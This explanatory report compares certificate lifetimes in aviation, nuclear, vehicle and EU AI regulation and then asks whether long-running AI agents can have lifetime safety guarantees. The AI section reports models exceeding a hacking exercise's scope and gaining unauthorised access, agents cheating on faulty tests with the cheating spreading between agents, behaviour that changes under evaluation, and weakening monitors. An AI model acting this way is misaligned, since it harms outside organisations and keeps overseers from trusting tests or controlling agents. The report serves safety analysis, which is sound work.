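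In an experiment on data science problems, agents proposed 288 changes to their own harnesses. Repeated evaluation later indicated that about a third met the improvement target, but the original validation, which used 48 tasks for each set-up, had accepted only two. Cai and colleagues re-examined one rejected change and found, with 95% confidence, that it raised the agent's success rate on the evaluation tasks by at least 5.5 percentage points.

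Their guarantees concern average performance, which can improve while a rare but serious failure becomes more common. For example, a change could raise an agent's success rate from 80% to 82% but make it delete a customer's files once in 1,000 tasks instead of once in a million. The deletions would lower the average by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a validation set of 48 tasks would have a 95% chance of containing none.

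## How long do official certificates last, and what ends them early?

A regulator can usually say exactly how long a certificate lasts. Unlike the safety certificates discussed so far, most official certificates confirm that a product or company meets a list of requirements and give no probability of failure. But regulators still have to choose a window, decide what evidence justifies renewal and define which changes require recertification.

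### Airliners and fatigue cracks

Every flight stresses an airliner's metal body, and over thousands of flights tiny cracks form. Where many similar parts carry the same load, such as the rivets in a long seam, cracks can grow in all of them at once while each is still too small for inspectors to find reliably. According to the FAA's *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011), this damage, called widespread fatigue damage, is certain in any aircraft that flies long enough without repairs.

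US rules therefore require a "limit of validity" for large airliners, set in flights, flying hours or both. The manufacturer has to show that the damage is unlikely before an aircraft reaches it. The FAA's *WFD Final Rule*, which introduced the requirement in January 2011, bans flights beyond the limit unless the agency has approved a longer one.

To set the limit, the manufacturer identifies the vulnerable parts. For each part that existing evidence does not already clear, engineers estimate when half the fleet would have developed the damage there. That date is far too late to serve as the limit, so the manufacturer schedules inspections, reinforcements or replacements before it. Measured wear determines how much maintenance a given limit needs. The manufacturer decides how much maintenance is worth paying for, and can propose a later limit if airlines accept more of it. The FAA lists economics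 among the factors in the choice.

New aircraft models can enter service before their fatigue test is complete. Until the FAA approves a full limit, each aircraft may make only half as many flights as the test has simulated. If the test has reached 60,000 flights, an airliner may make 30,000, which takes nearly 14 years at six flights a day. The manufacturer can raise this interim limit as the test continues.

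Anyone may apply for a longer limit, but *14 CFR Part 26* (OMB.report) classes the application as a major design change. The applicant must show that the aircraft will stay free of widespread damage up to the new limit. This may take another full-scale fatigue test, for which the FAA suggests allowing about four years. In that case, an airline whose oldest aircraft has three years left would probably have to park it before the test was finished.

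### Nuclear reactors

A US power reactor's first licence lasts at most 40 years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor License Renewal* attributes this figure to economic and antitrust considerations, not to any limit of the technology. But engineers then designed some parts for a 40-year life, which gave the figure a technical basis as well.

The owner can ask for up to 20 more years at a time. Under the NRC's *Issuance of a renewed license*, the new licence replaces the old one immediately and covers the remaining years plus the extra ones, up to 40 in total. An owner with 20 years left can therefore get a licence that runs until the plant is 60 years old. The law sets no final age, because owners can renew again after that (FindLaw, *Issuance of a renewed license*).

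A renewal focuses on ageing. The owner has to find every safety calculation that assumed a fixed operating period, such as the estimate of how brittle the steel reactor vessel becomes under 40 years of neutron bombardment. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, calls this kind of calculation a "time-limited aging analysis". For each one, the owner must show that the result still holds for the longer period, extend the calculation, or manage the ageing in another way. Calculations that do not depend on time carry over. The eCFR's *Standards for issuance of a renewed license* requires the regulator to find "reasonable assurance" that the plant will keep meeting the terms of its existing licence.

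Other countries rely on periodic safety reviews. European Union law requires one for every reactor at least every ten years. France sets no end date for its reactors and uses the ten-yearly review to decide whether, and on what conditions, each one may continue operating. These reviews also compare the plant with current standards and current knowledge of hazards such as floods, so they can uncover problems unrelated to wear.

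### Cars and cybersecurity

Cars become easier to hack over time because attackers learn, not because parts wear out. Nobody can test for this in advance the way engineers test an airframe. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a rule from a United Nations body that sets common vehicle standards, therefore has a separate certificate for the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find and fix weaknesses.

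That certificate lasts three years. Italy's transport ministry (2022) says that before issuing it, its assessors review the documents, audit the company on site, and audit it again if necessary. They then return at least every twelve months during the three years. If the certificate expires or the authority withdraws it, the authority can also withdraw the approval of every vehicle type that relied on it.

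UN Regulation 156 requires a similar three-year certificate for how a manufacturer handles software updates. A change in the rules can make such a certificate out of date. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, describes amendments under which each certificate must show which series of the regulation it covers, because a newer series may require the manufacturer to change its system.

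### Certificates under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, limits how long certificates from notified bodies last. These bodies are independent assessors that a government has authorised. *Article 44*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets a maximum of five years for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, and four years for AI in uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and biometric identification. A notified body can extend a certificate for further periods of the same length after a new assessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline.

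The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The delay covers the sections on classification, requirements and providers' duties. An annotated copy of *Article 44* shows that the article is in a later section, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It will have little effect until the requirements that a certificate confirms begin to apply. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published so far.

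The four-year limit will not affect most providers of AI for the listed uses, because they will assess their own systems and have no certificate to expire. Of these uses, the 2026 regulation's list of specialisms for notified bodies includes only biometric systems. A recruitment tool that never changes could therefore run for ten years without an outside assessment.

The warehouse robot is a special case because the 2026 regulation moved machinery out of the group of products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028. The regulation's list of AI Act articles that these additions must reflect does not include Articles 43 and 44.

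When a high-risk system is already on the market before the rules start to apply, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. Such systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a design change. A private company can therefore avoid the rules by not significantly changing an old system's design, even if the change would make it safer.

### Changes that need a new assessment

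Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a high-risk system that has passed its assessment must be assessed again after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that a modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee or plan it, and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

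Schnurr applies the definition of a substantial modification to a retailer that buys an AI tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses video, it has probably made a substantial modification. The retailer then takes on the legal duties of the system's provider. Retraining the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, or lowering the score needed to reach the shortlist, is harder to classify. The Commission was still preparing guidelines when Schnurr wrote in June 2026.

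When a change requires a new assessment, the EU's general guide to product rules allows the manufacturer to reuse tests of anything the change did not affect. But someone still has to work out what the change affected, which can be difficult for a neural network.

Providers can avoid many reassessments of a system that keeps learning in use, because changes they defined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to define that assessment. A broader definition covers more later changes but makes it harder for an assessor to check them all beforehand.

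US law has had a similar arrangement for medical devices since December 2022. When a manufacturer submits a device to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), it can include a predetermined change control plan. In its guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Any other change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness still needs one.

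For example, the maker of a program that estimates surgical risk might plan to retrain it every year on new patients and release the new version only if it passes a fixed accuracy test. If the plan allows an unlimited number of updates, the tests also need an error budget that covers all of them.

A plan can also be sound for one device but cause problems in another. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system's risk score helps set the alarm threshold of a second system, which monitors patients after surgery. The first system's maker recalibrates it under an approved plan, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the second system may set off its alarms too late, although nobody has modified it.

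### What the periods rest on

| Regime | Longest period | Evidence for an extension | What can end it early | If it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airliner structure | Set for each model, in flights or hours | Fatigue tests and analysis up to the new limit | Skipping maintenance that the limit depends on | The aircraft stops flying |
| US reactor licence | 40 years, then up to 20 more at a time | Evidence that the owner can manage ageing | Suspension or revocation | The reactor shuts down, unless a timely application is pending |
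| UN vehicle cybersecurity certificate | Three years | A new assessment of the company | Withdrawal | The maker's vehicle approvals are at risk |
| EU AI Act certificate | Five years for products, four for listed uses | A new assessment of the system | Substantial modification, suspension or withdrawal | Article 44 has no rule for systems already in use |
| US medical device with a change plan | No end date | None needed | A significant change outside the plan | Does not arise |

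Only the aircraft limit is based mainly on measured wear. It is also the only limit in the table that depends on use as well as time, so an aircraft that flies twice as often reaches it in half the time. The reactor's 40-year limit began as an economic choice, and evidence about ageing becomes relevant only when the owner asks for an extension.

The periods for vehicles and AI systems seem to have been chosen for administrative convenience. Every manufacturer gets the same three years, whether or not it has a long clean record. Under the AI Act, the maximum is the same for a system that changes every week as for one that never changes. A notified body may issue a certificate for a shorter period. Consistent with the confidence horizon, it could start a new system with one year and lengthen the window as evidence builds up, but Article 44 does not require this.

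### Renewal by date or by event

The main argument for renewal by date is that owners can miss events that make a certificate wrong. Scheduled reassessments can find these errors, just as proof tests can find hidden faults in an emergency brake. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of such an event, and the owner notices and corrects four out of five. That leaves a 2% chance a year of an unnoticed error. If the system is reassessed only after known events, the chance that the certificate is wrong reaches 33% after 20 years. A thorough reassessment every four years would keep it below 8%.

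A fixed date also means the owner does not decide when a review is due. If a substantial change triggers the review instead, the company that would pay for the new assessment is often the first to judge whether a change qualifies. Many small updates may each fall below the threshold but together produce a very different system.

A four-year certificate is a weak safeguard for a system that changes every month. If each of 48 updates has a 1% chance of taking the system below the required standard, there is a 38% chance that at least one does so before the certificate expires. An owner who reassesses only on fixed dates might not find out for years. Reassessing on fixed dates also wastes effort when neither the system nor its surroundings have changed.

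Event rules can discourage repairs, because a company that needs a new assessment for every security fix may delay the fix. EU product rules reduce this problem by treating software updates and repairs as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

Fixed dates and event triggers work well together, because scheduled reviews can find problems nobody noticed, while event triggers allow urgent problems to be handled before the next review. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines them for the most advanced models. A developer that signs it must review its safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. It must also update its risk report on a model when the grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold, for example after further training or access to new tools has made the model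 more capable. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed since the last report. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission presents the code as a practical way to comply, although following it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

Developers' own frameworks have also used both kinds of trigger. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements,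 which Anthropic counted in calendar time because it had no better measure of their effect. Its February 2026 rewrite calls for a risk report every three to six months.

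## Can an AI agent that runs indefinitely carry a lifetime guarantee?

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that works through tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser, a payment system or a company's files. It has no parts that wear out, so its owner may never plan to retire it. The owner can also run thousands of copies at once, and a large fleet can carry out almost a billion tasks in the three months between a developer's risk reports.

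An AI agent that runs indefinitely can carry a lifetime guarantee against some harms if its owner leaves it no way to cause them. No method yet guarantees the agent's behaviour in general for its lifetime, because the required failure rates are too low to confirm by testing and agents often break the assumptions behind the other methods.

### The size of the fleet

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent that handles invoices and customer records, and each copy does 1,000 tasks a day. If one task in a million ends in a catastrophic error, such as wiping a customer's records and their backups, the fleet makes ten such errors a day.

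| Copies | Catastrophic errors a year at one per million tasks | Error rate that gives a 99% chance of a year with none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 27,500 per trillion tasks |
| 100 | 37 | 275 per trillion tasks |
| 10,000 | 3,650 | 2.75 per trillion tasks |

Showing the rate in the last row with 95% confidence takes about 1.1 trillion tasks without a catastrophic error, by the formula behind Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. The whole fleet would need about 300 years to complete them. Shrinking the fleet does not shorten the test, because a smaller fleet is allowed more errors per task but also completes fewer tasks. With testing alone, it always takes about 298 clean periods to show, at 95% confidence, a 99% chance that the next period of the same length will be clean.

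The company could test in simulation instead, and 12 million simulated copies would finish in three months. It would then have to show that the simulated tasks match real ones.

An assessor who already has good reasons to trust the agent needs a shorter clean record. Under the rule of Bishop and colleagues, an assessor who is 96% certain that the agent has no fault capable of such an error can claim a 99% chance that none will occur over a further period as long as the clean record. But as with self-driving cars, probably nobody can justify 96% certainty about software this complex.

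### How well the usual assumptions hold

An AI agent's failures can be harder to define than a robot's collision with a person. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

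Those conditions were unusual, so 9 in 43 is not a failure rate for everyday use. "Beyond the intended scope" also depends on what the testers had in mind, whereas a certificate needs a failure event that someone can check. The agent's own judgement is a poor substitute. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

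Assessors can also miss failures, which makes their count too low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The search missed some transcripts, and staff did not find the fourth case, from January, until August. Until then, anyone relying on the record would have counted one failure too few. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan, and found no others as serious.

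Certificates also assume a fixed system. Developers usually keep a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged between updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that safety tests depend on this, because testers examine the same model that the public will use. A model that kept learning during use would gradually become different from the tested one. For example, it might learn that users who object to a refusal usually have good reasons, and so refuse less over time. The essay, published in January 2026, judged that the most advanced models were still some way from learning like this at scale.

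One of its suggested remedies is a limit on how far a model may drift before it is automatically re-evaluated. This could catch a fall in refusals, but not a change in the rate of a very rare error. If drift made catastrophic errors a thousand times more common, from 2.75 per trillion tasks to 2.75 per billion, the fleet would make about ten a year. A retest of 10 million tasks would have a 97% chance of finding none. Constant retesting also has a drawback, since a model that learns from everything it does could learn to pass the tests.

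The essay treats memory as a separate, milder case because looking up stored notes leaves the model's weights unchanged, and an operator can delete a harmful note. It concludes that tests of a frozen model stay valid until the next update, which is too optimistic for an agent that reads other agents' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty automatic test that correct code failed. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade.

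Working alone, agents built on one model cheated in 7% of cases. Vaid then let them read a shared record of their teammates' work, which labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Both groups had the same weights and the same rule against cheating. If one agent in ten saw an accepted cheat and the rest saw only honest work, the overall cheating rate would be 13%. A certificate for an agent therefore has to cover everything the agent reads as well as its weights.

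The same experiments undermine the assumption that failures are independent. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating spread even when it was caught. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat, almost always labelled "rejected", cheated themselves.

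A certificate against a fleet's first catastrophic error does not depend on what happens after it. But small violations can spread through the fleet before then, so the hazard may rise even though no catastrophe has occurred. Testing one copy at a time would miss the increase.

The effect varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the 256-agent networks moved to a second problem, none of their 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems, so 94% is not an estimate for agents in general. The 84 cases without cheating show only, with 95% confidence, that Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate in such cases is below about 3.5%.

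Tests are also less informative if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. The auditors linked the model's internal sense that it was being tested to a particular choice it made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for publishing little or nothing about whether those choices became safer or more dangerous. An assessor who counted only the other 57% of tests would need about 520 years of the fleet's work instead of 300.

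A small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a test environment, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but the previous version's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. If real work resembles the runs without the extra line, the model would cheat almost five times as often there as in tests it recognises.

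An assessor cannot correct for this by assuming that real behaviour is always worse than test behaviour, because test behaviour can also be worse. In the AISI incident, the model often concluded in its written reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was attacking were part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real. Monitoring agents at work does not fully make up for weak tests either, because several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

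One success is weak evidence that an agent will succeed again. Suppose an agent handles a certain request correctly 97% of the time, and each try is independent. The chance that it gets the request right five times in a row is only about 86%, and an agent that runs for years will meet the same request thousands of times.

### Limits that the agent cannot override

A guarantee that does not depend on how the agent behaves avoids all of these problems. Suppose the company's bank refuses any payment from the agents that would take the day's total above $50,000. The company then cannot lose more than $50,000 a day through these payments, no matter how many tasks the agents do, how the model changes, or whether they fail independently or behave differently in tests. This works like a robust invariant set, with the agents' requests in place of disturbances.

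The limit has to apply to the whole fleet, because a limit of $1,000 a day for each copy would allow 10,000 copies to lose $10 million a day. Like any receding window, a daily limit also doesn't bound the lifetime loss. A limit of $50,000 a day would allow almost $550 million in losses over thirty years. To bound the lifetime loss, the company has to give the agents a fixed sum with no automatic top-ups.

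Permissions can prevent only harms that someone can express as a rule about things like amounts, files or addresses. No such rule can stop an agent from giving a customer bad advice or persuading an employee to make a forbidden payment. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read confidential files and email anyone can leak the files.

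A limit also has to be enforced. In the four incidents Anthropic examined, Claude was told during testing that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet, so the limit existed only in the instructions.

If the agents request something forbidden once in 1,000 tasks, the fleet makes 10,000 such requests a day, or one every nine seconds, so even a brief gap in a limit is dangerous. The chance of a year without a forbidden action is therefore roughly the chance that no gap opens all year. The company now has to be 99% sure that a small piece of ordinary software stays correctly configured, instead of having to show that its agents make fewer than 3 errors per trillion tasks. Engineers can check the software by inspection, regular proof tests and sometimes a mathematical proof.

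### Clean restarts and expiring authority

Restarting an agent from a clean copy can remove bad habits it has picked up. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen an accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. Restarting removed most of the difference, but it does not remove the clean copy's own 32% rate, which returns with every restart.

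The operator also has to clean up whatever the new copy will read, because a fresh agent that opens a shared record containing an accepted cheat is likely to copy the cheat. When Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%, so deleting the entry is safer than correcting it.

Restarting an agent does not undo payments it has made or emails it has sent. The agent may also have left something that keeps running, such as a scheduled program that sends messages every night. Restarts do reduce the chance of new harm, and the operator can choose how often to restart by weighing the same risks as for other software, if anyone can measure how fast an agent's behaviour deteriorates.

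An agent's authority can also end without anyone deciding to end it. The company can issue passwords and access keys that stop working after 24 hours unless a person renews them. If the people in charge are ill, distracted or no longer employed, the agents lose access within a day. With permanent keys, the agents would carry on until somebody noticed and intervened.

Key expiry limits how long the fleet can run unsupervised, but does not make it safer in the meantime. At one catastrophic error per million tasks, the fleet would make an average of about ten errors before 24-hour keys expired, compared with 0.4 for one-hour keys. If somebody renews the keys every day indefinitely, the risk accumulates as if they never expired.

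Frequent renewal also takes work. Spending one minute a day on each of 10,000 copies would take about 21 people working full time. One person could renew all the copies with a single click, but that would mean little unless renewal depended on evidence, such as a day without unexplained requests for forbidden actions. Agents also need a safe way to stop when their keys expire. An agent cut off while moving a customer's records may leave half of them in the wrong place.

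### Learning without fatal mistakes

An agent that learns by trial and error has a further problem, because it cannot undo some errors. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no other information cannot tell which is which until it has made an irreversible choice.

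Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that under two assumptions, an agent that explores without limit will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. The first is that the agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal", which means that in every environment a computer program could simulate, its expected future reward gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable from its current situation, with probability 1. The second is that the real environment offers no course of action whose value approaches the maximum, meaning near-perfect rewards from then on.

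Under these assumptions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible when the agent no longer keeps getting recognisable opportunities in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can't destroy itself incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom to reach that state.

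The proof depends on the agent trying every plan again and again. Suppose the agent keeps getting the chance to try some plan but tries it only a finite number of times. A computer program could simulate an environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but where one more try would bring perfect rewards forever. An agent that must eventually do well in every such environment must therefore try again. If each try has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows.

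The theorem does not apply to an agent that stops exploring. In one example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until an unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the date never coming, and at first the second action is worth trying. If it tries that action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability rises to 102/103, and another try is no longer worth the lost reward. The agent may then miss the higher reward, but it also stops taking the risk of exploring.

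Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) quantifies the risk of catastrophe for an agent that runs for T steps. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Every action has some probability, which the agent never observes, of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own.

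They first proved that a mentor is not enough if the number of questions grows more slowly than T. The worst-case expected regret then approaches 1 as T grows, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some environment where the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help in the others.

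For example, suppose there are a million steps, 1,000 questions and about 31,600 sections. The agent has to guess in at least 97% of the sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. On the scale used in the proof, each wrong guess has, on average, about a 1 in 126,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. With some 480,000 wrong guesses, the agent has about a 2% chance of avoiding a catastrophe, compared with 100% for the mentor.

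Under stronger assumptions, both the total expected regret and the share of steps with a question approach zero as T grows:

- In similar situations, the mentor's action in one is almost as safe in the other. The difference in risk is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two situations.
- The agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and the set is simple enough to learn from examples. Technically, it has a finite Littlestone dimension, or it has a finite VC dimension and situations do not concentrate too heavily in a few places.
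- The agent can measure how far a new situation is from those it has asked about.
- The mentor is always available, and the agent knows T in advance.

The agent keeps a weighted vote among the candidate policies and updates the weights whenever the mentor answers a question. It asks the mentor at random now and then, and also whenever the present situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

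A run's accumulated risk never shrinks over time. But according to the result, an agent set up for a longer run can have a smaller total risk, because it uses a stricter standard for what counts as familiar.

An agent with no planned end has no fixed time horizon T. Plaut and colleagues note in their later paper that standard methods remove the need to know T. The usual one restarts the algorithm in blocks, each twice as long as the last. The bound on regret shrinks by a roughly constant factor from one block to the next, so the total stays finite even over infinitely many blocks. If the mentor never causes a catastrophe, this gives a lifetime guarantee, provided the first block is long enough.

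The required length of the first block depends on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. If one number is enough, and the unknown constants in the bound equal 1, the first block must be about 3.6 trillion steps long to keep the lifetime risk below 1%. The company's fleet would take about 980 years to complete that many tasks. With ten numbers, the first block would need more than 10¹²⁵ steps, and language models describe situations with thousands of numbers. On the same assumptions, the bound on questions in a one-year run would exceed the fleet's total number of tasks, so it would not rule out asking the mentor about every task.

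The later paper acknowledges this weakness and adds that the method needs perfect detection of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has achieved. It also extends the result to tasks where actions have lasting effects and the agent must earn rewards as well as stay safe. The agent's total reward falls behind the mentor's by an amount that grows more slowly than T.

If a mentor has a constant risk of catastrophe at every step, it will eventually cause one, so matching its record does not guarantee the agent's safety over an unlimited lifetime. Without a mentor, an agent can sometimes learn safely by declining to act in unfamiliar situations. But *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) shows that if every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to explore, and its regret must grow in proportion to time.

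Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, prove a safety result with no time limit. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent initially believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is a large number. After long experience of good rewards, it believes it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected future reward falls to −1 or below.

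Let E be any event that a computer program can recognise, and let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises it. If L is at least 2 to the power K(E) + C, where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own choices will never cause E unless a mentor has already caused it.

Each extra bit in the description of a harm doubles the L required. A harm that takes 1,000 bits to describe, or about 125 characters of text, needs an L above 10³⁰⁰. The bound on how often a mentor must take over for safety grows in proportion to L, so for complicated harms it no longer guarantees that these interventions are rare.

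No computer can carry out the agent's calculations, so nobody can build it exactly as defined. It would avoid beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might create a successor without the safeguard, which a mentor might be unable to stop. Expiring keys would help only if the successor needed them.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees and that the main alternatives are inadequate. Their approach needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

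The fleet calculation supports the view that testing is not enough, because no practical test can distinguish 3 errors per trillion tasks from 3 per billion. A proof can establish any rate that follows from its assumptions.

A proof applies to a mathematical model, and *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that the physical world is too complex to model and measure well enough for strong guarantees about AI. Dickson expects, at most, guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

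The incidents of 2026 give this objection some support. A world model of AISI's exercise might well have covered the simulated network and left out the people outside it. In the tests that Anthropic investigated, a proof that Claude could not reach the internet could have been correct and still useless, because the real machine had a connection missing from the world model. As with a flawed proof for a robot, even a 10% chance that the world model is wrong can outweigh any improvement in the proved failure rate.

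Defenders can reply that a world model only has to include everything that might happen, not predict what will. The proof for the aisle robot covers every push up to the assumed limit without predicting any of them. But a model that allows for too many possibilities may leave no safe behaviour, as the same example showed.

The owner can also watch for signs that the model is wrong and stop the agent when they appear, as the drone's monitor does. This helps only if the signs come before the harm. A guarantee over a short period is still useful if the agent can stop safely when the period ends, though relying on such a guarantee means giving up the lifetime one.

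AI systems have become much better at writing machine-checked proofs since 2024, so the labour of proof is less of an obstacle. But better proofs do not show that the world model and the specification match reality, which is Dickson's objection. Sengupta also acknowledges that whether such guarantees hold after an agent rewrites itself is still an open conjecture.

One option is to prove a narrower claim. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that verification of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues propose could establish that the mentor is safe. Jackson and colleagues apply the same idea to the monitor that checks a car's commands. For the company's agents, proving that no sequence of requests can move more than $50,000 a day requires a model of the bank's ledger and a few rules, whereas proving that the agents never mislead a customer would require a model of what customers believe.
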